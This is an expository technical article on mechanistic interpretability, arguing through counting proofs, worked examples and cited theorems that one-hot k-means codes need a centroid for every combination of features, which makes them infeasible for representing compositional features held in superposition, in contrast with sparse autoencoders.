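# Why one-hot codes cannot represent compositional features held in superposition

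## One-hot codes, sparse codes and the linear superposition hypothesis

A one-hot code describes a thing by picking one entry from a fixed list. The code is a row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of that entry. For example, k-means clustering, a method for compressing signals and grouping data, produces a one-hot code for vectors. It stores K vectors and replaces each incoming vector with the nearest stored one.

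Interpretability researchers can use k-means to describe a language model's internal state with a one-hot code, which picks a single vector from a stored list. Many prefer a code that describes the state as a sum of several stored vectors, because they suspect that the network builds the state by adding up parts. If this linear superposition hypothesis is right, a one-hot code should describe the state poorly unless its list is enormous, since every mixture of parts would need its own entry. Good results from a short list would be evidence against the hypothesis.

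### Activations, features and linearity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, each token has an *activation*, a vector x of d numbers. The dimension d is around 512 in small research models and several thousand in larger ones.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text, such as how positive its sentiment is or whether it is about dogs. A more precise definition is hard to give. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions and leans towards one that ties features to the neurons of a sufficiently large network, but warns against settling on any definition too early.

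What matters for k-means is how features enter the activation. Number the features from 1 to n, and write zᵢ for the intensity of feature i on the current input and aᵢ for its direction in activation space. Under linear representation,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

with zᵢ = 0 for every feature that is absent. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), splits the idea into two conditions. *Composition as addition* means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their separate vectors. *Intensity as scaling* means that a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "legal text" the direction (0.6, 0.8). A French legal text then has the activation (1.6, 0.8), and one with twice the legal intensity has (2.2, 1.6).

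"Linear" describes only the step from features to activation. The network can compute the features from the text using as complicated a function as it can implement, and the function for a feature such as sarcasm is presumably complicated.

Olah stated the two conditions explicitly because *Toy Models of Superposition* had mixed them up with a separate claim, that each feature occupies a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes that claim. The day of the week, for example, might lie on a circle. Such a feature can still add to others and scale with intensity, so it can be linear in Olah's sense. It doesn't make the problem easier for k-means, which has more points to cover on a circle than along a single direction.

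### Superposition

*Superposition* means that a layer with d dimensions represents n features, where n is greater than d. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the features' directions are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, in which one active feature also looks like a faint trace of many others. A network can tolerate interference if s, the number of features active at once, stays small.

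Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it began to store the others too, using directions that were not all orthogonal. The *linear superposition hypothesis* proposes that activations in real models are also sums of scaled feature directions, with more features than dimensions and few features active on any one input.

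*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three arrows of length 1 in the plane, set 120 degrees apart. A dark red with intensities (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with intensities (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of the three arrows cancel out. If at most two of the three primaries may be active, the salmon is excluded and every point represents exactly one colour. Two dimensions can then hold three features, but mixtures of all three can't be represented.

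Garg and colleagues proved that a linear readout can recover the intensity of each of n features to within a fixed error if at most s are active at once and the number of dimensions, d, is of the order of s² log n. For a fixed s, n can therefore grow exponentially with d. Nobody knows n for a real model. Olah based his guess on a dictionary of 13 million features that Anthropic extracted from its model Claude. The dictionary included some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops there, so he inferred that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features.

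Ivanitskiy and colleagues compress the whole regime into one chain:

active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ patterns of active features

Here s is the number of active features, d is the number of neurons and n is the total number of features. The last term is the number of *combinations*, meaning sets of features that are active together. A sparse code has to store something for each feature, whereas a one-hot code, on the argument below, has to store something for each combination.

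### How k-means and sparse autoencoders describe an activation

Given N activations x₁, …, x_N, k-means looks for K vectors c₁, …, c_K that minimise

D = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

the average squared distance from an activation to its nearest stored vector. The stored vectors are the *centroids* and the full set is the *codebook*. The algorithm starts from some guess, often K activations picked at random, and alternates between two steps:

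- Assign each activation to its nearest centroid.
- Move each centroid to the mean of the activations in its group.

The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to a group, so neither step can raise D. The procedure therefore converges, though possibly to a local minimum with a higher D than another starting point would have given. The centroids are then fixed, and the code for a new activation is the index of the nearest one.

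A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild activations from a sparse code. With M stored vectors wᵢ it computes

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = max(0, uᵢ·(x − b) + tᵢ)

Here b is a fixed offset, and uᵢ and tᵢ are the learned weights and threshold that determine whether entry i switches on and how strongly. The stored vectors form the *dictionary*, and the number of nonzero fᵢ on an input is that input's *L0*. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Their training objective is the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. A later variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

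### k-means as a dictionary with one entry in use

K-means is a special case of the autoencoder's sum, in which the offset is zero, one fᵢ equals 1 and the others equal 0. For this reason, *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) calls clustering "an extreme sparse representation". Its algorithm learns a dictionary for any chosen number of entries per signal. If the user allows one entry and fixes its coefficient at 1, the algorithm updates each entry to the mean of the signals assigned to it, so the procedure is k-means. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) also shows that the training loss of an autoencoder with a one-hot encoder and a linear decoder is the k-means objective.

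A *top-1 code* lies between a one-hot code and a sparse code: it picks one entry but can scale it. Signal-processing engineers call this gain-shape vector quantization. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) choose the entry whose inner product with x is largest in absolute value and use that inner product as the coefficient. They describe the method as "just slightly more powerful" than ordinary k-means.

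| Code | L0 | Coefficient | Possible reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot (k-means) | 1 | fixed at 1 | K points |
| Top-1 | 1 | free | K lines through the origin |
| Sparse (SAE) | a few | free | weighted sums of a few entries |

The free coefficient lets a top-1 code represent a feature's intensity. If a feature appears alone at strengths 1, 2 and 3, k-means needs three centroids, while a top-1 code needs one entry. The coefficient doesn't help with composition. With the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), no rescaling of either one gives (1, 1). A third entry in the direction of (1, 1) would represent that point but not (1, 2).

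Coates and Ng tested separately how the stored vectors and the way a code uses them affect image classification. They learned dictionaries of 1,600 entries from small image patches, encoded images with them, and trained a classifier on the result. A dictionary learned with the top-1 rule gave 71.4% accuracy when they also encoded with the top-1 rule. The same dictionary gave 78.7% with sparse coding, about the same as the 78.5% from a dictionary trained for sparse coding. The lower accuracy therefore came from using the stored vectors one at a time, not from the vectors themselves. The experiment measured classification accuracy rather than reconstruction error, but k-means imposes the same restriction.

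### Distortion and variance explained

The quantity D above is the *distortion*, the mean squared distance between activations and their reconstructions, and it can be computed for any code. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the total variance V, the mean squared distance of the activations from their own mean. *Variance explained* is then 1 − D/V, which is zero for a codebook whose only centroid is the mean.

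In a simple example, two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each is independently on or off with equal probability. The activation is (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). The mean is (½, ½), and every point is at squared distance ½ from it, so V = ½. The best possible codebooks score as follows.

| Centroids K | Distortion D | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 50% |
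| 3 | 0.125 | 75% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |

With K = 2, an optimal codebook has its centroids at (0, ½) and (1, ½). It records the first feature exactly but replaces the second with its average, ½. The error reaches zero only at K = 4, when every combination has its own centroid. A sparse code achieves zero error with two entries, one per feature, and would need twenty entries for twenty features.

A second formula for variance explained is also in use. It divides each activation's squared error by its squared distance from the mean, averages these ratios, and subtracts the average from 1. Suppose half the activations lie at squared distance 1 from the mean with squared error 0.5, and the other half lie at squared distance 100 with squared error 10. The standard definition gives about 90% and the second formula gives 70%, so scores from the two are not comparable.

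### The argument and where it can fail

The case against one-hot codes now fits in five lines.

1. Activations are sums of features that occur together, each scaled by its own intensity.
2. The features combine in many different ways.
3. A one-hot code can output only the vectors in its codebook.
4. So a codebook that reconstructs activations accurately must be about as large as the set of combinations.
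5. So if a much smaller codebook does well, that counts against line 1 or line 2.

A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, describes a small example of the situation in line 4. It discusses what the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe called a "local" code, which has a separate neuron for each combination of shape and colour. k-means on composite activations would likewise produce a centroid for each combination.

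Such centroids can be easy to read, so readable clusters do not settle the matter. The post *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* makes a practical case for the one-hot view, using 2,048 clusters of activations from the open language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A second language model could tell a cluster's top examples from a random assortment about 97% of the time, against 79% for SAE features. The author suggests that part of the gap arises because each cluster had far more candidate examples from which to choose its top twenty. Several clusters contain the word "in", one after a verb, another in medical text, and another at the start of a sentence. Each has an obvious label that names two properties. A codebook of combinations would look the same, so the evidence has to come from reconstruction error.

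Line 1 fails if activations are not sums. Researchers often support line 1 by showing that a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, can read a feature. But *Beyond Decodability*, a study of vision models, found networks where a linear probe could read the features even though the representation lacked additive structure. Plain addition can also lose relations between features, the subject of *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024). If the vectors for colours and shapes are added, a red square beside a blue circle gets the same vector as a blue square beside a red circle.

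Line 2 is a claim about both text and networks, and it fails if real inputs contain only a small share of the possible combinations of features. For example, Python code and sonnets seldom appear in the same text.

Line 3 is true by construction, so an objector can only switch to a different code, such as top-1, and ask how much of the argument still holds.

Line 4 implicitly assumes that different combinations lie far apart compared with the acceptable error. If a few strong features carry most of the variance, a short codebook can score well while representing all the weak ones poorly. The two-centroid codebook above, for example, got half the maximum score with one feature missing entirely.

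Line 5 needs a standard for "does well". A high k-means score is evidence against superposition only if k-means would score lower on activations that really were sparse sums of features, so we need to calculate its score on such activations.

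## Why one centroid is needed for each combination of features

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

Four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes. A network could represent them with sixteen neurons, one for each, so that a red circle and a red square switch on different neurons. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called any scheme with one computing element per entity a local representation. Another network could use eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and represent a red circle by switching on the red neuron and the circle neuron. Thorpe devised both codes. Olah's informal note (2023), also titled *Distributed Representations*, calls the eight-neuron code compositional.

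Suppose we run k-means on activations from the eight-neuron network. Each activation is a row of eight numbers, with a 1 for the colour, a 1 for the shape and zeros elsewhere. Sixteen different rows occur. A codebook needs sixteen centroids to reproduce them all, and k-means has then rebuilt the local code. A sparse code needs eight entries. The gap widens with every further property, such as size or texture:

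| Properties with four values each | Centroids | Sparse dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 40 |

The codebook stores the same information many times. Four of the sixteen centroids contain their own copy of "red" when there are two properties, and 262,144 centroids do when there are ten. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) attributes the advantage of sparse codes to avoiding such copies. In a clustering, each region of the input space has its own parameters, so the number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. A sparse code uses the same stored vector for many inputs that lie far apart, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The paper puts nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees and Gaussian mixtures in the same class as k-means.

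### Composition and superposition

Four on/off neurons would be enough instead of eight, since they have sixteen possible patterns and each coloured shape can have its own. Thorpe included this code too. Its patterns are assigned arbitrarily, so in general no weighted sum of the four neurons indicates whether a shape is red.

Researchers call both the eight-neuron and the four-neuron code "distributed", but Olah argues that they use opposite strategies. The eight-neuron code uses *composition*, representing an object by combining independent features, while the four-neuron code uses *superposition*, representing more items than it has neurons.

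A layer of m on/off neurons has 2^m patterns, and a pattern used by one of the two strategies is unavailable to the other. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so the layer can represent at most m features. If the items never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent up to 2^m items, though retrieving them requires a nonlinear readout.

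Most features fall between these extremes. An object usually has one main colour, and a sentence covers only a few topics. Olah calls this limited composition. Combinations of many features are rare, so the network can use the patterns they leave free to represent other features. Thorpe's remaining code works this way. Its colours share one group of neurons and its shapes share another, so neurons A and B together represent "green" and neurons D and E together represent "square".

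For 1,000 features, the number of bits needed to distinguish all permitted combinations depends heavily on the limit:

| Permitted combinations of 1,000 features | Number of combinations | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| any set of features | 2^1000 | 1,000 |
| exactly five active | about 8.25 trillion | 43 |
| exactly one active | 1,000 | 10 |

The linear superposition hypothesis describes the middle row. Allowing only five active features cuts the requirement from 1,000 bits to 43, which leaves ample room for superposition but still allows trillions of combinations. The number of combinations falls to the number of features only in the bottom row, so a network can easily be sparse enough for superposition but far from sparse enough for a one-hot code.

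### The count and its proof

Suppose each of n features is either on or off, with exactly s of them on at a time. Each active feature i adds its direction aᵢ to the activation with strength 1. There are C(n, s) ways to choose which s features are on, so if every combination occurs, a one-hot code needs C(n, s) centroids for zero error.

The proof assumes that no set of 2*s* feature directions is linearly dependent. Vectors are *linearly dependent* if some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals the zero vector.

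1. k-means outputs the same vector for every activation in a group. If two different activations share a centroid, at least one of them has an error. Zero error therefore takes at least one centroid per distinct activation.
2. Suppose two sets of features, S and T, give the same activation. Subtract one sum from the other. Features that belong to both sets cancel, which leaves a sum of directions with weights +1 and −1 that equals zero. The sum involves at most 2s directions, so by assumption it must be empty, and S and T are the same set.
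3. Different sets therefore give different activations. There are C(n, s) sets, so the codebook needs C(n, s) centroids.

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements, has the same result for features of any strength. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states it as a standard proposition and calls its assumption reasonable when there are at least 2s dimensions. With fewer, the assumption must fail, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent.

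Two combinations of features can share a centroid if they produce the same activation. For example, if four features have the directions right, left, up and down in the plane, and two are active at a time, then "right and left" and "up and down" both give the zero vector. The six pairs produce five distinct activations, so five centroids suffice. In a layer of 512 dimensions with five active features, the assumption that every combination produces a different activation is much easier to satisfy, since it only requires that no ten directions be linearly dependent.

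Linear independence guarantees that activations differ, but the difference can be very small. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses a stronger condition. For a constant γ between 0 and 1, any weighted sum of up to 2s directions must be at least γ times as long as its vector of weights. Two different sets of s features differ in at least two features, so their activations are at least γ√2 apart. With s and γ fixed, random directions meet the condition with high probability once d is of the order of log n. The error of a codebook with fewer centroids than combinations has to be calculated separately.

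The formula gives these numbers for two examples:

| Features n | Active at once s | Sparse dictionary entries | Centroids C(n, s) | Centroids that contain a given feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 100 | 161,700 | 4,851 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 8,250,291,250,200 | 41,251,456,251 |

If smaller sets of features occur as well, the counts rise slightly, to 166,751 and about 8.29 trillion. Ivanitskiy and colleagues count patterns this way, summing C(n, i) from i = 0 to s. For a layer of 512 neurons, their ordering runs from 5 active features to 512 neurons, 1,000 features and 8.29 trillion patterns.

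A codebook needs C(n, s) centroids to cover every combination of s active features out of n, which is roughly nˢ/s! when n is much larger than s. With five active features, doubling n doubles the size of the sparse dictionary but multiplies the size of the codebook by about 32. With 1,000 features, allowing a sixth to be active multiplies the codebook by about 166 and adds no entries to the dictionary.

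No training set could contain enough examples to learn such a codebook. Even if each of the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used had a new combination, they would cover only about a thousandth of the 8.25 trillion possible ones. A realistic n is probably far above 1,000. With 10 million features and five active at once, there are about 8 × 10³² combinations. These counts assume that every combination occurs, and they would be lower if some features tend to appear together.

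### Graded intensities

Features that vary in strength need even more centroids. If each feature has L possible strengths, each combination of s features produces Lˢ different activations. With three strengths, the smaller example needs 4,365,900 centroids instead of 161,700. If the strengths vary continuously, the number is infinite.

A single feature of continuous strength can produce infinitely many activations, and a top-1 code can represent that feature with one entry. The infinite number of activations is therefore a weak argument for composition. The test of composition is whether a top-1 code can also represent several features at once.

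A top-1 code can't represent every combination of two independently varying features, however many entries it has. The features' activations fill part of a plane, but the code can represent only the points on one line per entry, and no finite number of lines covers a region of a plane. Similarly, a code with k active entries can represent only the points in a finite number of k-dimensional subspaces, which can't cover the s-dimensional region filled by s independent features if k is less than s.

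Peng and colleagues prove this as part of a broader theorem. They require the intensities to be *rich*, meaning that for each set of s features, the intensities that occur do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Features whose intensities are always in a ratio of 1:1 or 1:2 would fail this requirement, and a top-1 code could give each pair of features one entry for each ratio. Yes/no features also fail it, but a top-1 code still needs C(n, s) entries for them because the counting proof assumes that no two combinations lie on the same line through the origin.

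The theorem also covers dictionaries that are too small. Any exact dictionary with fewer than n entries must use at least 2s of them on some input. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk. The word "sidewalktree" would describe this view more briefly than two separate words. But to describe a tree standing alone, the speaker would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree". A one-hot codebook contains only words like "sidewalktree", and it can't add a second word to correct the first.

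These results concern exact reconstruction, which no practical code achieves on real activations. They rule out a perfect top-1 code but do not establish how accurate an imperfect one might be.

### Can the network tell which features are active?

The counting proof requires only that different combinations of features give different activations. The network might still be unable to distinguish these combinations, in which case k-means would discard nothing that the network uses. Results on *support recovery*, the problem of finding which features are active, partly address this objection.

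Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a readout that a single network layer can compute. It takes the inner product of the activation with each feature's direction, subtracts a threshold, and sets negative results to zero. If the directions have length 1, the inner product for an active yes/no feature is 1 plus interference from the other active features, while for an inactive feature it is interference alone. The readout identifies the active features as long as the threshold separates their inner products from those of the inactive features.

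The number of active features that can be read out reliably depends on how their interference adds up. The inner product of two well-spread directions is about 1/√d in size. In the worst case, all s contributions have the same sign and sum to about s/√d, so the readout is reliable only for s up to the order of √d. If the active features are chosen at random, contributions of opposite sign partly cancel and the total is closer to √(s/d). The readout then works with high probability for s up to the order of d/log n.

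Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where every pair of feature directions has an inner product of either +1/7 or −1/7. With three features active, an active feature scores at least 5/7 and an inactive one at most 3/7, so a threshold between these values always separates them. There are 20,876 sets of up to three features. A one-hot code would need one centroid for each set, while a sparse code would need only 50 entries. With six features active, the worst-case ranges overlap, but the readout still succeeds on the particular set they show.

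More complex decoders can handle more active features for a given d. Garg and colleagues compare linear readouts with basis pursuit, a classical method that finds, among all the intensities consistent with the activation, those with the smallest total absolute value. The table gives orders of magnitude for n = 1,000 and s = 5, using natural logarithms and omitting constant factors.

| Requirement | Dimensions | n = 1,000, s = 5 |
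|---|---|---|
| Different sets give different activations | 2s | 10 |
| Basis pursuit recovers the intensities | s log(n/s) | 26 |
| A linear readout recovers them to a fixed error | s² log n | 173 |

Garg and colleagues also prove that linear readouts need at least on the order of (s²/log s) log(n/s) dimensions, so they can't do much better than the last row. Adding a bias and a nonlinear activation function to the readout doesn't change this requirement much. Since language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, their later layers could plausibly read individual features out of a combination of five, but whether a trained model does so has to be tested.

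### The regions of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can also sort activations into regions, and using several entries at once allows it to form more of them. A TopK autoencoder with M entries scores each entry and keeps the k highest. Activations for which it keeps the same k entries form one region, so there can be up to C(M, k) regions, one for each possible set of k entries.

Budd and colleagues prove that the regions in which a TopK autoencoder activates the same k entries form a *power diagram*. k-means divides space into a Voronoi diagram, in which each point belongs to its nearest centre. A power diagram generalises this by giving each centre a weight that enlarges or shrinks its region. In a TopK autoencoder, the centre of each region is the average of the encoder vectors of the k active entries. An autoencoder with 1,000 entries, five of them active, can therefore have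 up to 8.25 trillion centres without storing any of them, whereas k-means must store K centres to get K regions. Unlike the output of k-means, the autoencoder's output also varies within a region, because the coefficients can change.

C(M, k) is only an upper limit on the number of regions, because some may be empty. Suppose the activations lie on a line and the three encoder vectors are −1, 0 and 1, with all thresholds at zero and k = 2. The vectors selected are 1 and 0 to the right of the origin, and −1 and 0 to the left. The pair −1 and 1 is never selected, so one of the three possible regions is empty.

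The autoencoder also has less freedom than k-means in placing its centres. Budd and colleagues give the example of a regular hexagon. Four encoder vectors have six pairwise averages, but no choice of four vectors puts those averages at the hexagon's six corners. k-means could place a centroid at each corner. So a one-hot code can suit data made of unrelated clusters better. The autoencoder's shared vectors help when the regions have parts in common, as they do if activations are sums of features.

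### Mixtures and products of mixtures

A theorem in *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?* (Montúfar and Morton, 2014) similarly compares two ways to build a probability distribution over V yes/no variables. A *mixture of products* picks one of K components at random and then sets each variable independently, using that component's probabilities. A *restricted Boltzmann machine* instead combines H two-way choices, one for each of its hidden on/off units. Each unit contributes a factor that is a mixture of two components, and the model multiplies the H factors together and rescales the result.

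Montúfar and Morton show that the mixture needs K = 2^H components to reproduce every distribution that the Boltzmann machine can produce, as long as H is at most three quarters of V. With 100 variables and 50 hidden units, the Boltzmann machine has 5,150 parameters, while the mixture needs about 10¹⁵ components and 10¹⁷ parameters.

The lower bound follows from a distribution that the Boltzmann machine can approach for suitable values of H and V. This distribution spreads its probability evenly over 2^H rows of bits, any two of which differ in at least two places. Suppose a mixture equals this distribution. Each component sets each bit independently, so a component that gave positive probability to two of these rows would also give positive probability to a row that differs from one of them in a single place. That row is not one of the 2^H, so its probability must be zero. Each component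 can therefore produce only one row, and the mixture needs at least 2^H components.

A mixture model with K components most closely resembles k-means with K centroids when it assigns each input to its most probable component. Both models then divide the inputs into at most K regions. The hidden units of a Boltzmann machine can produce a number of regions exponential in the number of parameters.

The analogy is loose in other respects. The theorem is about reproducing probability distributions exactly, not about squared error. Hidden units multiply probabilities, whereas features under the linear superposition hypothesis add vectors. Any number of hidden units can be on at once, so the count is 2^H rather than C(n, s). Montúfar and Morton also prove that when H is between 3 and V/2, the Boltzmann machine cannot represent some mixtures with the same number of parameters. The theorem supports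 the general idea that combined choices can be exponentially more compact than a single choice, but the count for activations depends on the linear-independence proof.

### "Cannot" means "not at a feasible size"

A one-hot code can fit any finite set of activations with zero error if its codebook has one centroid for each distinct activation. This is true whether the activations are sums of features or random points. Similarly, a mixture of product distributions with 2^(V−1) components can represent any distribution over V binary variables.

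*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) considers a codebook with a separate entry for every possible 128-token text that the language model GPT-2 could read. This codebook would reproduce every activation perfectly, but because GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, it would need 50,257^128 entries, or about 10⁶⁰².

One-hot codes "cannot" represent compositional features in the sense that the required codebook is too large to store or to learn from any available data. A low k-means error is informative only when the number of centroids, K, is far below the number of feature combinations. Near-zero error is expected when K approaches the number of activations.

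### Message length and dictionary size

Although the codebook is enormous, the one-hot messages are short. Identifying one of K centroids takes log₂ K bits. With one centroid per combination, K = C(n, s), so the message takes 17.3 bits for three features out of 100 and 42.9 bits for five out of 1,000. A sparse code that lists each active entry separately takes 3 × log₂ 100 = 19.9 bits and 5 × log₂ 1,000 = 49.8 bits in the same two cases. The list is longer because it specifies an order that doesn't matter. If the sparse code encodes the active set as a whole, the two messages have the same length.

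The waste is in the stored vectors. Suppose each vector has 512 numbers of two bytes each. The example with 1,000 features then compares as follows for 8 billion activations:

| | Stored vectors | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 8.4 petabytes | 43 gigabytes |
| Sparse code that names the active set | 1 megabyte | 43 gigabytes |

Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a decoder takes a fixed number of bits to store, so with enough data the messages make up most of the total. The sparse dictionary reaches this point almost at once, but the one-hot codebook's messages would take more bits than its stored vectors only after about 1.6 quadrillion activations.

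The paper's comparison using GPT-2 shows the same pattern. It bounds the length of a message by L0 × (B + log₂ D), where L0 is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits per coefficient and D is the number of dictionary entries. A sparse autoencoder with 25,000 entries, 65 of them active, and 7-bit coefficients needs about 1,405 bits per token. The paper gives 13,993 bits for the one-hot code, but this appears to come from multiplying B by log₂ D. The stated formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits, and a coefficient fixed at 1 needs no bits, which leaves 1,999. The one-hot message is therefore only about 1.4 times as long as the autoencoder's, and it is lossless, whereas the autoencoder explains 93% of the variance. The dictionaries differ far more in size, with 25,000 entries for the autoencoder and 10⁶⁰² for the one-hot code.

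Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits, holding the reconstruction error constant. The autoencoders with very few active entries needed wide dictionaries, and their entries looked like whole digits from the data. The autoencoder with the shortest description length had entries that looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. When many entries were active, they looked like small fragments. Reducing the number of active entries therefore moved the dictionary towards storing whole combinations, as the counting argument predicts. Even the sparsest of these autoencoders, however, was less restrictive than a one-hot code.

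### Reading "red" from a local code

A linear probe's success at finding individual features is no evidence that the underlying code is compositional, and Olah warns against using this test to detect a local code. In the sixteen-neuron code for coloured shapes, a probe that adds up the four neurons for red objects detects red perfectly, even though the code has no single feature for red, only a separate feature for each of the four kinds of red object. A probe can likewise detect a feature from k-means labels by giving a weight of 1 to every centroid whose combination includes that feature.

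A local code also permits some readouts that a compositional code does not. A weighted sum of the local code's sixteen neurons can select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. No weighted sum of the compositional code's eight neurons can do this, because the two accepted objects together activate the black, white, circle and triangle neurons once each, and so do the two rejected objects. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so the accepted objects can't both score above a threshold while the rejected ones both score below it.

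The local code is at a disadvantage when the probe has to learn from examples. If the training data contain red circles and red squares but no red triangles, the probe won't learn to give the red-triangle neuron any weight, so it will fail to identify a red triangle as red. In the eight-neuron code, a probe can learn "red" from circles and squares as a single weight on the red neuron, and that weight also works for triangles.

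## How slowly k-means error falls as centroids are added

A codebook with no error needs one centroid per combination, but researchers run k-means with thousands or perhaps millions of centroids, not trillions. A codebook of that size leaves some error, and the amount depends on how fast the error falls as the number of centroids, K, grows.

### Two features, then a thousand

In the earlier example, two fair yes/no features put every activation at one of the four corners of a square. The distortion was 0.5 with one centroid, 0.25 with two, 0.125 with three, and zero with four. With two centroids, the codebook split on one feature and used the average, ½, for the other. With three, two corners still shared a centroid.

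The same construction works for n fair features. A codebook with K = 2^m centroids can assign one centroid to each combination of values of m features and set every other feature to ½. It explains m/n of the variance, so each doubling of the codebook resolves one more feature. With 100 features, 16,384 centroids resolve 14 of them and explain 14% of the variance.

Sparse features need a different construction. In this example, exactly five of 1,000 features are active on each input, all with strength 1, and the features have orthogonal unit directions. Each feature has one centroid. An activation is equally far from the centroids of its five active features, so we assign it to one of them at random. We can then calculate the variance explained in three steps.

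1. Each feature is on with probability 0.005 and has variance 0.005 × 0.995. The total over 1,000 features is V = 4.975.
2. Within the group for one feature, that feature is always on and contributes no variance. The other four active features are a random choice from the remaining 999, so together they have variance 4 × (1 − 4/999) = 3.984.
3. The codebook therefore explains 1 − 3.984/4.975, or 19.9%.

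Centroids for pairs, triples and quadruples of features work in the same way:

| Active features that each centroid specifies | Centroids | log₂ K | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 19.9% |
| 2 | 499,500 | 18.9 | 39.9% |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 27.3 | 59.9% |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 35.3 | 79.9% |
| 5 | 8,250,291,250,200 | 42.9 | 100% |

Explaining the first fifth of the variance takes a thousand centroids, and each further fifth multiplies the number of centroids required by about 200 to 500.

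Superposition hardly changes these figures. A thousand directions can't all be orthogonal in a layer with 512 dimensions, but if features switch on independently, the total variance is still the sum of their separate variances, whatever the angles between their directions. Fixing one feature therefore removes as much variance as before, and one centroid per feature still explains about a fifth of the total.

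These codebooks come from a construction, and k-means might find better ones. Weidmann and Vetterli (2012), in *Rate Distortion Behavior of Sparse Sources*, give a reason to expect only modest improvement. They studied how many bits it takes to describe a sparse row of zeros and ones when some errors are acceptable. The error falls almost linearly with the number of bits, so a nearly optimal encoder can write down the positions of the ones until its bits run out. In an earlier report with the same title, Weidmann and Vetterli (2001) give a formula for rows with a fixed number of ones. For five ones among 1,000, ten bits remove about 23% of the error, and the bits needed to specify a pair, triple or quadruple remove about 44%, 64% and 82%. The construction comes within five percentage points of each of these figures.

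The comparison isn't exact, because the formula assumes an encoder that can compress many rows together, which k-means can't do. The formula also restricts the reconstructions to the possible rows and the all-zero row, whereas a centroid can take fractional values. An entropy argument below gives a cap that allows for fractional values. In a closely related example, no codebook of 1,000 centroids can explain more than 26%.

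### Zador's theorem

For continuous data, a grid shows how the error depends on dimension. If we divide a cube of side 1 in d dimensions into small cubes of side 1/m and put a centroid in the middle of each, we need K = m^d centroids. The mean squared error is (d/12) × 1/m², which equals (d/12) × K^(−2/d). Doubling K divides the error by four on a line, halves it in a plane, and reduces it by 0.27% in 512 dimensions.

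Zador's theorem extends this rate to data of almost any shape. In the form stated by Koyuncu (2020), in *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center*, the smallest possible distortion for large K is

D ≈ κ_d × ‖f‖ × K^(−2/d)

where f is the probability density of the data, ‖f‖ is a number that is larger for more spread-out data, and κ_d is a constant that depends only on d. Zador first worked on the problem in his PhD thesis in the 1960s. A complete proof came much later, from Graf and Luschgy, according to Boutoille and Pagès (2026), in *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences*.

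Better placement of the centroids changes only the constant factor in the error. *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (Pagès, 2007) compares the grid with the best possible codebook for data spread evenly over a cube. In high dimensions the factor drops from d/12 to about d/17.08, so the best codebook has only about 30% less error than the grid.

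The theorem applies only when K, the number of centroids, is large enough to divide the space finely in every direction. Cutting each of just 15 directions in half would take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 cells, twice as many as a codebook of 16,384 centroids provides. The theorem is therefore of little use for estimating the actual error at feasible codebook sizes in 512 dimensions.

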